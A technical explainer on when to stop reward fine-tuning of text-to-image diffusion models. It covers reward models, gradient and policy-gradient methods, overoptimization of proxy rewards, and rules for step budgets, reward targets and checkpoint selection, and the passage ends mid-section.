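# When to stop reward fine-tuning of a diffusion model, and which checkpoint to keep

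## Reward fine-tuning and the problem of when to stop

Reward fine-tuning adjusts a working image generator so that its images score higher on an automatic measure of quality. The generator is usually a diffusion model, the kind of system behind Stable Diffusion, and the measure is usually a second neural network that estimates how much people would like a picture. The pictures improve with the score at first, but later they get worse while the score keeps rising. Somebody has to decide when to stop training, or which saved copy of the model to keep, generally without a reliable measure of how good the pictures are.

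### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from an array of random noise, x_T, and removes the noise in steps, commonly fifty. At each step, a neural network takes the current array, the text prompt c and the step number, and estimates the noise still present. A fixed formula, the sampler, uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner array. This produces x_{T−1}, then x_{T−2}, and so on down to x_0, the finished image. (In Stable Diffusion, the array is a compressed representation, and a decoder turns x_0 into pixels.) Two images from the same prompt differ because they start from different noise.

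At any step, subtracting all of the estimated noise at once, instead of a little of it, also gives a guess at the finished image. This guess is blurry early on but close to x_0 near the end, and several fine-tuning methods use it as a shortcut.

Pretraining teaches the network to predict the noise that its trainers add to real captioned images. The resulting model imitates its data, and data from the web include many dull, ugly or badly captioned pictures. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that most uses of a diffusion model have little to do with how closely it matches a data distribution. People want pictures that look good and show what the prompt describes.

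### Reward models

A text-to-image reward model takes an image, usually together with its prompt, and returns a single number r(x_0, c). Most of them start from a vision-language network such as CLIP, which encodes pictures and text so that the two can be compared, and adjust it on human judgments. The judgments typically come in pairs: one prompt, two images, and a person who marks the better one. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, give the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers image A to image B is

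P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores one point above B on this scale, the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only score differences, so an absolute score means nothing by itself. The reward model also scores images unlike any the annotators saw, but their comparisons don't constrain those scores.

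Four reward models come up again and again in this literature.

- The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP image features. Its training data are 176,000 ratings that people gave to images on a scale from 1 to 10. It ignores the prompt, and Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images are mostly artwork.
- HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) scores an image against its prompt. Annotators compared images that a wide range of generators had made from prompts in two collections, DiffusionDB and COCO Captions.
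- PickScore does the same job and starts from the same large CLIP network as HPSv2, but its pairs come from a web app whose users generated images for themselves and then rated them.
- ImageReward also learned from human preference pairs and also scores image and prompt together. It builds on BLIP, a different vision-language network.

The descriptions of HPSv2 and PickScore follow Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, who fine-tuned on both.

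### Raising the score

Fine-tuning tries to maximize the average of r over prompts and starting noise. Each training step draws some prompts, generates images, scores them and slightly changes the diffusion model's weights. Training steps are different from denoising steps. A run of 2,000 training steps on a 50-step model performs the whole 50-step generation at every training step. Many runs instead freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). The trainer periodically saves a copy of the trained weights, called a checkpoint.

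The methods differ in how they use the reward model. Gradient-based methods such as ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp use its derivative. Because the reward model is a neural network, they can compute how a small change to the image would change the score, then backpropagate through the final denoising steps to update the weights. DRaFT-K does this through the last K steps, and Clark and colleagues got the best reward for the compute they used with K = 1. Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO use only the value of the reward. They treat denoising as a sequence of decisions and make the decisions that led to high-scoring images more probable. This works with any score, even a non-differentiable one such as JPEG file size, but it needs many more scored images. On the LAION predictor, Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raises the score more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient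 methods of Black and colleagues.

### The stopping problem

Clark and colleagues used several methods to raise a model's LAION score. With each one, the images improved at first, but the model eventually collapsed and produced nearly the same high-scoring picture over and over. Black and colleagues found an odder failure when they rewarded a model for images that a vision-language model would describe in the words of the prompt. When prompts asked for a given number of animals, the diffusion model wrote the number in the picture instead of drawing that many. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

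This is usually called reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines as optimizing an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective degrades. "Overoptimization" is the more useful term here because it emphasizes how far the run has gone.

Suppose a run saves checkpoints θ_1, θ_2, …, θ_n. Let R(θ_t) be the average proxy reward of the images from checkpoint θ_t, which is the score that training maximizes. Let G(θ_t) be the average gold score of the same images, based on a measure we would trust, such as many careful human ratings. We want the checkpoint with the highest G, but the run records only R.

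G is missing mostly because measuring it takes too many human judgments. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao et al., 2024) compared one finished model with its base model on 400 prompts, with three participants judging each, for a total of 1,200 judgments. Evaluating twenty checkpoints the same way would take 24,000, and the trainer would need the results during the run.

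A hypothetical run shows why R cannot substitute for G. In this example, R is a score on the LAION scale, and G is the percentage of comparisons in which careful judges prefer the checkpoint's image to the base model's.

| Training step | R (observed) | G (not observed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 5.5 | 50 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 61 |
| 400 | 6.8 | 66 |
| 600 | 7.4 | 58 |
| 800 | 8.0 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 12 |

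The checkpoint with the highest R is the worst in the table, much worse than the base model. G peaks at step 400, but the peak can't be seen in R, which climbs by 0.6 just before it and by 0.6 just after. The habit of training until the curve flattens leads to a worse checkpoint, since R has hardly begun to flatten at step 1,000. The trainer wants any checkpoint in the stopping window, where the model beats the base model and has not yet visibly degraded. In this run the window includes steps 200 and 400, and perhaps 600, depending on how its images look.

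If training ends early enough, the last checkpoint has both the highest R and the highest G. But R looks the same when training runs too long.

### Why held-out prompts do not help

Someone used to training classifiers would hold out some prompts, score the model on them, and stop fine-tuning when the score starts to fall. This works in supervised learning because the held-out examples have correct labels, so a model that has only memorized its training set scores worse on them than on the training set.

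The held-out prompts are scored by the same reward model used in training. If r and the gold measure g are on a common scale, we can write r = g + e, where e is the reward model's error on a given image. R is then the average of g plus the average of e, and fine-tuning raises whichever is easier to raise. If the reward model overrates saturated colour, a saturated picture scores too high under any prompt, including one that training never used. The average of e therefore rises on the held-out prompts too, and the validation curve rises along with the training curve.

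Clark and colleagues ran something close to this test, and changing the reward model reduced the improvement far more than changing the training prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.2695 on the HPSv2 benchmark. Fine-tuning it for HPSv2 with DRaFT-1, on training prompts from the benchmark's own dataset, raises the score to 0.3467. Using prompts from a separate collection, Pick-a-Pic, raises it to 0.3332, more than four fifths of that gain. When they trained on PickScore instead and scored the result with HPSv2, they got 0.2875, less than a quarter of the gain. Not all of that shortfall is error, because the two reward models measure somewhat different things, so training on PickScore should improve the HPSv2 score less than training on HPSv2 itself.

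Those scores all come from test prompts, so the HPSv2 models would easily have passed a check on a validation split. Yet Clark and colleagues describe their DRaFT-1 samples on HPSv2 as overfit to the reward, less diverse and less photorealistic. They also saw a visible flaw carry over to new prompts, where a model trained on a mix of rewards sometimes produced elaborate images when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

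The same thing happens with a policy-gradient method and a narrow training set. Black and colleagues trained on the names of 45 common animals, using the LAION score as the reward, and tracked the reward on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects. The reward carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects. They rightly reported this as good generalization, but it also means that the LAION predictor probably makes the same mistakes on pictures of the new animals as on pictures of the training animals.

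Hong and colleagues measured one part of the error directly. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible defect such as a distorted object, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and the LAION predictor did so in 84, worse than chance. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 133 pairs and tied in seven. Their training experiments used Janus-Pro, which builds images token by token rather than by denoising, so the mix of defects may differ from what a diffusion model produces. But if a reward model can't distinguish a sound tennis racket from a bent one, its scores on held-out prompts won't reveal bent rackets either.

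A validation split can detect when a model has improved only on the prompts it trained on. With 45 animal names, this is worth checking. Overoptimization is a different problem, and G can fall even when a run passes this check at every checkpoint.

### Other things called early stopping

In reward fine-tuning, "early stopping" usually means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of the run. Clark and colleagues use the term this way, evaluating checkpoints from across the run in the hope that early ones, with less reward, generalize better. Black and colleagues chose by eye, keeping each method's last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate. They didn't use a more elaborate method because work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggested that the standard remedy, a penalty for moving away from the base model, might amount to early stopping.

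Two papers use the phrase, or language very like it, for something else. DRTune, the gradient-based method that Wu and colleagues introduced, has an "early stop" inside the generation of each training image. At every training step the algorithm draws a random number between 1 and m, halts denoising when it reaches that step, and jumps straight to the guess at the finished image. The best m in their tests was about 0.4 times the number of denoising steps, so 20 for a 50-step model. This saves computation and speeds up convergence. A run of 2,000 training steps remains a run of 2,000 training steps. (Confusingly, the same paper also uses the phrase in the ordinary sense, when it reports that early stopping kept reward hacking out of FDXL 1.0, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that Wu and colleagues trained for 1,900 iterations.)

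AdaScope, a method from May 2026, limits reinforcement learning to part of the denoising trajectory. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that updates to the last denoising steps bring little reward and encourage overfitting to fine detail. They therefore score the predicted final image at successive denoising steps and, once the gains level off, apply no updates to the remaining steps. A similar test with a CLIP score decides where to begin. On average, the trained span ran from about step 5 to about step 32. They write of "terminating" training when reward gains saturate, but this refers to which denoising steps are trained, not when to end the run.

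If its explanation of the late steps is right, AdaScope may delay the decline in quality, but it does not identify when the decline begins. The AdaScope comparisons measured how long each method took to reach a fixed score. With AdaScope, DDPO reached a PickScore of 22 in 5.4 hours instead of 13.2. AdaScope has no rule for deciding whether 22 was a good score at which to end the run.

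## How quickly gradient-based methods overoptimize

Gradient-based methods vary widely in how quickly they overoptimize, despite their reputation for collapsing within a few training steps. One published run had gone wrong after 14 updates, but another reportedly avoided reward hacking through all 1,900 of its updates. When a run does collapse within a few steps, the trainer has little chance to save a checkpoint before the model is ruined. Much of the variation comes from settings such as the learning rate, which are separate from the choice between DRaFT, ReFL and AlignProp.

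### From the score back to the weights

Leaving out the random noise that some samplers add, one denoising step is

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t + b_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t).

Here ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, θ stands for the trainable weights, and the sampler fixes the numbers a_t and b_t. The network uses the same weights at all T steps, so a small change to θ affects the finished image x_0 through T different routes. The chain rule adds them up:

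∇_θ r = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (∂r/∂x_0) · J_1 J_2 ⋯ J_{t−1} · b_t ∂ε_θ(x_t, c, t)/∂θ,

with J_s = a_s I + b_s ∂ε_θ(x_s, c, s)/∂x_s.

The factor ∂r/∂x_0 gives the change in score for a small change to each value in the image. Each matrix J_s relates a small change in x_s to the resulting change in x_{s−1}, so the product carries the score's sensitivity back to step t. The last factor relates the noise estimate at step t to the weights. The term for the final denoising step (t = 1) contains no J, while in a 50-step model the term for the earliest step (t = 50) contains 49.

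Full backpropagation keeps every term. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that a naive version needs about a terabyte of GPU memory for Stable Diffusion. They reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training only LoRA weights and using gradient checkpointing, which stores a fraction of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass.

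DRaFT-K treats x_K as a constant, which leaves only the terms from t = 1 to K. DRaFT-1 therefore keeps a single term with no J in it. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") gets more gradient signal from each image. It generates an image as DRaFT-1 does, adds a little fresh noise to the finished image n times, removes that noise with one network call each time, scores the results and sums all the gradients. With n = 2, Clark and colleagues found that it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for around 10% more computation, since two extra network calls add little to the 50 that made the image. But it uses three reward queries per image instead of one.

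ReFL stops denoising at a random step between 1 and m and jumps to the predicted image, as DRTune does. The reward model scores that prediction, and the gradient passes back only through the network call that produced it. With m = 1, ReFL is the same as DRaFT-1. Clark and colleagues ran ReFL with m = 20 and 50 denoising steps.

Prabhudesai and colleagues' AlignProp always finishes the image but draws a new K for every update, uniformly from 0 to 50. The gradient passes through about 25 denoising steps on average, and the last steps contribute to nearly every update while the earliest contribute to almost none. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, users of its public AlignProp trainer can set the range, with (0,50) given as the example, or choose a fixed cutoff. A run labelled "AlignProp" may therefore have used a different range or a fixed K.

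### Why a gradient needs fewer updates

DDPO never differentiates the reward model. In its simplest form, the update direction for one image is

r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c),

where p_θ is the probability density of the denoising step that the sampler happened to take. The sum points toward making that whole denoising path more probable. The reward, which Black and colleagues measure against a running average for the same prompt, only sets the sign and size of the push. A single number can't show which part of the picture earned it, so that information emerges only from many scored images.

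A rough calculation shows how much the gradient helps to raise the score. A 512 × 512 colour image contains d = 786,432 values. Changing the image by a small distance ρ in the direction of the gradient raises the score by about ρ‖∇r‖. A random change of the same length typically shifts the score by ρ‖∇r‖/√d, about 1/887 as much, and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The real gap between methods that use the gradient and those that don't is smaller, because a diffusion model can't change pixels independently and its samples differ in more useful ways than random pixel noise.

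Gradient-based methods have the same advantage in exploiting the reward model's mistakes. With r = g + e, as before, ∇r = ∇g + ∇e, so each update follows the gradient of the error as well as that of the quality. Suppose a reward model overrates a faint grain that the base model never produces. DRaFT can start adding grain at its first update because the gradient already points toward more grain, whereas DDPO can't reinforce the grain until a sampled image happens to contain a little.

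Clark and colleagues show a deliberate version of this. They rewarded a diffusion model when an image classifier labelled its pictures of a mouse as a cat. The fine-tuned model left the shape of the mouse mostly unchanged and gave it cat-like texture, because the classifier relied heavily on texture. The gradient steered the model toward this weakness without anyone specifying it.

### Sharp reward surfaces

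Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture flips a classifier's answer. They suspect that the damage comes from places where the score changes steeply with the image. Their measure of sharpness is the largest drop in score within a small distance ρ, averaged over images:

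S = E[ r(x) − min_{‖δ‖<ρ} r(x + δ) ].

In practice, one step of length ρ against the gradient approximates the minimum. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K, sharpness S had a correlation of −0.80 with the images' PickScore and −0.67 with their ImageReward.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any score that rises steadily during a run will correlate negatively with one that falls steadily. Both scores are also only proxies for human preference. Kim and Sim's proposed remedy is a better test. Before each update, it shifts the image and the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the score, then uses the gradient computed there.

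On the HPSv2 benchmark prompts, ordinary AlignProp raised the training score, HPS v2.1, from 23.57 to 24.93, while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With the modified gradient, HPS v2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. The larger rise in the training score suggests that the remedy did more than slow the run down. In a study of two larger models, 17 annotators preferred the modified versions of ReFL and DRTune in 57% to 68% of comparisons, though Kim and Sim treat this only as supporting evidence. Their main text doesn't give the training step at which hacking begins, so the paper is better evidence about the cause of the decline than about its timing.

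But sharpness can't explain every collapse. The LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so the average reward over all prompts and starting noise is greatest when the model always produces the one picture the predictor scores highest. Total collapse is therefore the exact optimum of the training objective, however smooth the predictor is. If the reward model takes the prompt as input, the optimum becomes one best picture per prompt, and varying the image when only the noise changes still doesn't increase the reward. Clark and colleagues applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, randomly switching off as much as 95% of it during training, and the diffusion model still lost its diversity.

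### Full backpropagation

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that with full backpropagation, their model collapsed within two training epochs, producing the same image for every prompt. They attribute this to overoptimization and responded by randomly truncating backpropagation.

In contrast, other groups found that full backpropagation raised the reward too little. Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-50 for 10,000 steps and reached an HPSv2 score of 0.3033, a gain over the base model less than half as large as DRaFT-1's. Wu and colleagues found that full backpropagation failed to optimize the reward at all.

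Long chains train badly because of the product of J matrices. If each J stretched the signal by 20%, nine of them would multiply it by about 5, and 49 would multiply it by about 7,600. Clark and colleagues measured gradient norms that grew with K, and Wu and colleagues saw them climb steeply from about K = 15. The gradient's direction also changes. Beyond K = 30, the DRaFT-K gradient is almost at right angles to the DRaFT-1 gradient, so the two methods change the weights in nearly unrelated directions.

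Two fixes support this explanation. Clark and colleagues varied the clipping norm, the length above which training shrinks a gradient, from 0.001 to 1,000. The smallest value substantially improved DRaFT-50's performance and the largest hurt it, while DRaFT-1 performed about the same at every setting. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient at the network's input, which replaces each J_s with the number a_s. AlignProp then needed about half as many iterations to reach a similar reward.

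The two-epoch collapse may not have been overoptimization. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.00002 in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and huge gradients at a high learning rate could break a model before it learns to exploit the reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues don't report the reward at the point of collapse, which would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the score is high when every image looks the same, the run has overoptimized and an earlier checkpoint should be better. If the score is low, training has probably broken the model, and the trainer should try a smaller learning rate or tighter clipping first.

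The number of updates in two epochs is also unclear. Prabhudesai and colleagues define an iteration as one step of gradient descent, but they don't give the batch size or the number of iterations in an epoch. If an epoch is one pass over the prompts and the batch size is 32, as it was when Wu and colleagues reran AlignProp, an epoch would take 2 updates on the 50 animal names in the aesthetic experiments and 75 on the 2,400 HPSv2 training prompts. Two epochs would then be 4 or 150 updates, depending on which prompt set the model collapsed on, and Prabhudesai and colleagues don't identify it.

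### Does a smaller K give more time?

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several choices of K by training on HPSv2 for 100 epochs. The average reward was 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with random K. (Their scores are on a scale ten times that of Clark and colleagues; the base model gets 2.74 on their training prompts.)

These averages of the proxy reward show that random truncation raised the score further than K = 1 or K = 10, but not that it delayed the decline in quality. Prabhudesai and colleagues present random truncation as a defence against overoptimization, yet they also list overoptimization among the method's limitations and had to stop their aesthetic runs early.

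The ranking doesn't hold across papers either. In the HPSv2 runs of Clark and colleagues, K = 5 scored highest at 0.3500, K = 1 and K = 10 were close behind, and K = 30 fell to 0.3116. Wu and colleagues gave every method two hours on four A100 GPUs, and AlignProp had the lowest HPS v2.1 score at 34.04, compared with 37.62 for DRaFT-10 and 39.02 for DRaFT-LV. Each AlignProp update takes longer because the gradient passes through more steps, so it makes fewer updates in the same time.

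The DRaFT-1 update changes the whole denoising process because every step shares the trained weights. Although the last denoising step mostly settles fine texture, the damage is therefore not confined to surface detail. When Clark and colleagues applied the LoRA weights only in the last M steps of generation, M had to be at least 10 to 20 to produce substantial changes, even though training had differentiated only a few steps. A small K makes training more stable and reduces the compute it needs, but a more stable optimizer may exploit the reward model's flaws sooner.

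### Training steps, reward queries and hours

Comparisons of speed depend heavily on the unit, so the table reports the main runs in the same units. DDPO's number of training steps follows from its setup, in which each round generates 256 images and makes four updates.

| Run | Training steps | Reward queries | Wall-clock time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT, small runs (including LAION score on 45 animals) | 2,000 | 8,000 (24,000 for DRaFT-LV) | about 1.5 hours on 4 TPUv4s | LAION runs: better images at first, near-identical ones later |
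| DRaFT, large runs (including HPSv2) | 10,000 | 160,000 (480,000 for DRaFT-LV) | about 8 hours on 16 TPUv4s | DRaFT-1 on HPSv2: high score, images overfit to the reward |
| DDPO, LAION score on 45 animals | about 780 | 50,000 | about 4 hours on a v4-64 TPU pod | Score of 7.4 |
| DDPO, ImageReward on four prompts | about 390 | 25,000 | not reported | LAION score falls on one prompt |

DDPO reached a score of 7.4 in fewer than 800 updates, because each update averages over 64 images and all 50 denoising steps. That isn't slow in training steps, but it takes many more images than gradient-based methods use. If the 200-fold speed advantage that Clark and colleagues report counts reward queries, their fastest method matched DDPO in fewer than 250 queries, or between 20 and 60 training steps depending on the variant. About 97% of a 2,000-step run would then come after the model had passed DDPO's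 final score.

A run on four prompts gives a rough estimate of how soon a policy-gradient method overoptimizes. Black and colleagues trained one model on ImageReward and also scored its images with the LAION predictor. For "four wolves in the park", the LAION score dropped within 25,000 queries. They judged this "not severe or unreasonably fast", and the images still looked good at 20,000 queries. The other three prompts showed no comparable drop, so averaging the scores over all four could easily have hidden the drop for the wolves prompt.

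Prabhudesai and colleagues report that, on identical hardware, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. The base model already scores 2.74, so this comparison covers only the start of each run. In two-hour runs, Wu and colleagues' gradient-based method, DRTune, raised the average LAION score to 10.36, above the highest rating that the predictor's human raters could give.

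### How many steps are "a few"?

The shortest time on record for a truncated method also comes from Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose ReFL images were overoptimized after 14 gradient steps. Runs with lower learning rates may take many more steps, because Adam and AdamW, the optimizers used in these experiments, rescale the gradient so that one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At Prabhudesai and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001, 14 updates can move a weight by about 0.014. The same movement takes 35 updates at the 0.0004 used in the small DRaFT runs, and 700 at the 0.00002 used by Wu and colleagues and by Kim and Sim. This conversion is rough, because batch sizes and LoRA dimensions also differed, but it suggests that lowering the learning rate can stretch a few steps into several hundred with the same method.

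The reward model also matters. Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped their aesthetic runs at epoch 7 because the images no longer matched the prompt once training passed a certain score. They attribute this to reward models that ignore the prompt and are trained on relatively small datasets. Yet in their results table, AlignProp has an aesthetic score of 8.94 after 100 epochs. If both descriptions are right, that model was trained for 93 epochs past their stopping point.

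They describe no such early stop for HPSv2, which does take the prompt as input. Human participants preferred images from AlignProp trained on HPSv2 to the base model's images 79.2% of the time for quality and 65.6% for matching the text, with 500 responses to each question. This is direct evidence that a gradient-based run can end inside the stopping window.

Kim and Sim provide more evidence, though only from other reward models. Their ordinary ReFL run, without the modified gradient, raised the training reward, HPS v2.1, from 23.57 to 34.95 on the benchmark prompts. PickScore also rose, from 20.55 to 21.96, as did ImageReward, from −0.069 to 0.794. AlignProp gained little reward in their experiments, yet its PickScore fell. A large rise in the training score is therefore not enough to show that a run has gone too far.

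Narrow prompt sets probably make overoptimization start sooner. The clearest collapse Clark and colleagues report occurred at some point within 2,000 updates of four images each, in a run that used 45 animal names as prompts and a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. The longest run reported to be free of reward hacking, the 1,900 iterations that produced FDXL 1.0, used a reward that does depend on the prompt and a larger base model.

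Gradient-based methods don't always collapse within a few steps. That description fits one group's full backpropagation, if their epochs were short, and ReFL at what was probably a high learning rate. A step count from one paper is a poor guide to a run with a different learning rate, batch size, prompt set or reward, so a trainer has to work out the checkpoint spacing for each run.

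## Setting step budgets, reward targets and checkpoint spacing before the run

Before a run starts, a trainer can decide how many training steps to allow, whether to stop at a particular reward score, how often to save a checkpoint, and which prompts to hold out for judging the result. None of these decisions requires measuring true quality during the run. A trainer who writes them down can't quietly change them later when the reward curve looks promising.

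### Fixed step budgets

The simplest rule is to train for a set number of updates and keep the last checkpoint. Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT for either 2,000 or 10,000 updates. Hugging Face's public trainers for AlignProp and DDPO both default to 100 epochs. In DDPO, an epoch is one round of generating images and updating on them. Black and colleagues made four updates per epoch in their experiments, and at that rate 100 epochs would come to 400 updates, about half the length of their LAION run.

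These numbers describe how long people trained, not when quality peaked, and Clark and colleagues' LAION runs collapsed within their budget.

Some groups set the budget in GPU-hours instead. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave every run 288 GPU-hours on one task and 144 on another. Each update uses 1,152 images (24 for each of 48 prompts), so 100 updates use more than twice as many images as the whole DDPO run on the LAION score.

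GenEval is a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt. In published comparisons of the time needed to reach a GenEval score of 0.95, DiffusionNFT was 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, an older method that also uses only the value of the reward. A time budget copied from a Flow-GRPO run would therefore let DiffusionNFT keep training long after it reached that score.

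### Why a budget transfers poorly

Even with one method, the right number of steps varies a lot. Passaro and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, which trains a model on its own images and weights each by how far its score exceeds the average for its prompt. The coefficient β sets how strongly the updates pull the model back toward the base model. Their second task, OCR, rewards legible text in the image. The table gives the first step at which each of three random seeds reached a set score. Learning rate, batch size and LoRA rank were the same throughout.

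| Task and target score | β | Steps to the target, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, 0.95 | 1 | 160, 100, 210 |
| GenEval, 0.95 | 2 | 160, 140, 130 |
| GenEval, 0.95 | 3 | 210, 180, 170 |
| OCR, 0.96 | 2 | 60, 80, 60 |
| OCR, 0.96 | 4 | 110, 120, 140 |
| OCR, 0.96 | 5 | 140, 130, 140 |

At β = 2, changing the task and its prompts cut the average time to reach the target proxy reward from 143 steps to 67. Doubling β on OCR raised it from 67 to 123. The first row is the most discouraging, because only the random seed changed and the slowest run still took more than twice as long as the fastest. A budget of 150 steps would have stopped one of those runs 50 steps after it reached the target and another 60 steps before it did. Nobody has published a comparable table for the step at which true quality peaks.

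Learning rate and batch size, which Passaro and colleagues held fixed, also affect how far the model moves in a given number of steps. With Adam, a higher learning rate lets each weight move further, as the 14-update ReFL run illustrated. A larger batch averages out more of the gradient noise, so successive updates point in more similar directions and the model moves further.

LoRA settings have an effect that is easy to miss. LoRA adds (α/r)BA to a weight matrix, where A and B are thin trainable matrices of rank r and α is a constant. B normally starts at zero. If Adam moves each entry by at most about η per update, no entry of B exceeds nη after n updates. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, so the r cancels, and no entry of the added matrix exceeds about

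α · n · η · (largest entry of A).

Passaro and colleagues used α = 64 and a learning rate of 0.0003. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) used the same learning rate with α = 4. If the entries of A are of similar size, the same number of updates can move the weights up to 16 times as far in the first setup as in the second. Copying the budget therefore requires copying α as well as the step count and learning rate.

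### A timing result from ReDiF

ReDiF trains a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 to make an image in five denoising steps instead of 50. For the reward, frozen image encoders such as CLIP measure how similar the copy's image is to the one the original model makes from the same noise and prompt. Tighkhorshid and colleagues tracked the average reward over 20 epochs for many combinations of encoders. Most of the gain came in the first ten epochs, and every encoder-based reward peaked between epochs 12 and 17. They regard training beyond that point as overoptimization, because the reward stays high or keeps rising while the samples no longer improve.

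There is little evidence that the maximum of the reward marks the right place to stop. The reported results come from epoch 20, after the reward had peaked in every run, between epochs 12 and 17. In one run extended to 50 epochs, the sample stayed stable for a few epochs past 20, and structured artifacts had appeared by epoch 35. Each epoch's average also rests on only 16 images. Once a noisy curve levels off around epoch 10, its highest point will fall somewhere in the second half of the run even if nothing changes there. The runs also shared prompts and random seeds, so their agreement on when the reward peaks is weaker confirmation than it seems.

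Tighkhorshid and colleagues warn against treating the window as a constant, because the onset of overoptimization "is not a property of the reward alone." The same rewards stayed useful for longer on a second model, which makes 64 × 64 images of ImageNet classes. Its FID, a quality measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, barely changed between epochs 100 and 200. The researchers attribute the delay to the smaller space of images that training can explore. That may be right, but the two setups also differed in batch size, in the variety of prompts or classes, and in the pull toward the original model (absent for Stable Diffusion), any of which could have delayed overoptimization.

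ReDiF set the length of training separately for each model, at 20 epochs for Stable Diffusion and 100 for the ImageNet model, by measuring FID on images from prompts or classes excluded from both training and evaluation. The result was used only once. This is a better way to set a budget than borrowing one, and it suits ReDiF especially well because the aim is to reproduce what an existing model does. If a run is meant to change the style of the pictures, its outputs will move away from the reference images even when it is succeeding, so relying on FID could lead to stopping too soon.

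### Ending a broken run early

Sometimes the proxy reward itself falls during training. In Passaro and colleagues' GenEval runs with β = 4, the reward peaked between steps 170 and 240 for all three seeds and then declined, and one run collapsed. Continuing such a run to the end of its step budget wastes computation and leaves a poor last checkpoint.

*KINESYS* (Frahm, Qi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes an image editor for a single request, such as adding smoke that resembles the smoke in a reference photograph. Each run has up to 100 updates. After step 50, it ends early if the training reward, averaged over the last ten steps, stays more than 0.3 below its peak for three steps in a row. The program then restores the run's best saved weights.

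The threshold of 0.3 is specific to the EditReward reward model and would need resetting for any other. The rule is useful alongside a fixed step budget because it catches optimization that has gone wrong, but it misses overoptimization, where the reward keeps rising.

### Stopping at a reward target

A trainer can also stop at the first checkpoint whose proxy reward reaches a set value. Unlike a step budget, this rule adjusts to the speed of training. If halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps a run takes but otherwise leaves its path unchanged, the same reward target will still stop the run at the same point on that path, whereas the old step budget would stop it halfway there.

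In the hypothetical run from the opening section, a reward target of 6.8 would have stopped training at step 400, the best checkpoint. A target of 8.0 would have let it continue to step 800, where judges preferred the base model's images 61% of the time. Both targets look equally reasonable on the reward curve. To choose between them, the trainer needs some information about true quality, usually from an earlier run whose images people had judged.

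Passaro and colleagues used reward targets to compare methods. Every ten training steps, they scored the model on all the test prompts for its task, 2,212 for GenEval and 1,018 for OCR. For each seed, they kept the first checkpoint that reached the target. A configuration counted as successful only if all three seeds reached the target within the hours allowed. The time limit matters because some runs never do. For example, RAM with β = 4 failed to reach 0.95 on GenEval. For such runs, their full results use the checkpoint with the highest reward.

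The first checkpoint to reach a target is often a slightly lucky one. Suppose each of the 2,212 GenEval prompts gives one image that either passes or fails, and the model's true pass rate is 0.945. The standard error of the measured rate is then

√(0.945 × 0.055 / 2,212) ≈ 0.0048,

so the model has about a 15% chance of scoring 0.95 or more on any one evaluation. If three successive checkpoints are all at 0.945 and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears to reach the target is about 39%. Requiring two consecutive evaluations above the target would make this much rarer, at the cost of ten more training steps. With only 200 prompts, the standard error would be 0.016, and a gap as small as the one between targets of 0.95 and 0.96 would be lost in the noise.

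A target can also fall between two checkpoints. RSM, one of the methods compared, went from 0.94 to 0.97 in a single checkpoint interval, so Passaro and colleagues evaluated it at 0.94.

### What matching on the proxy shows

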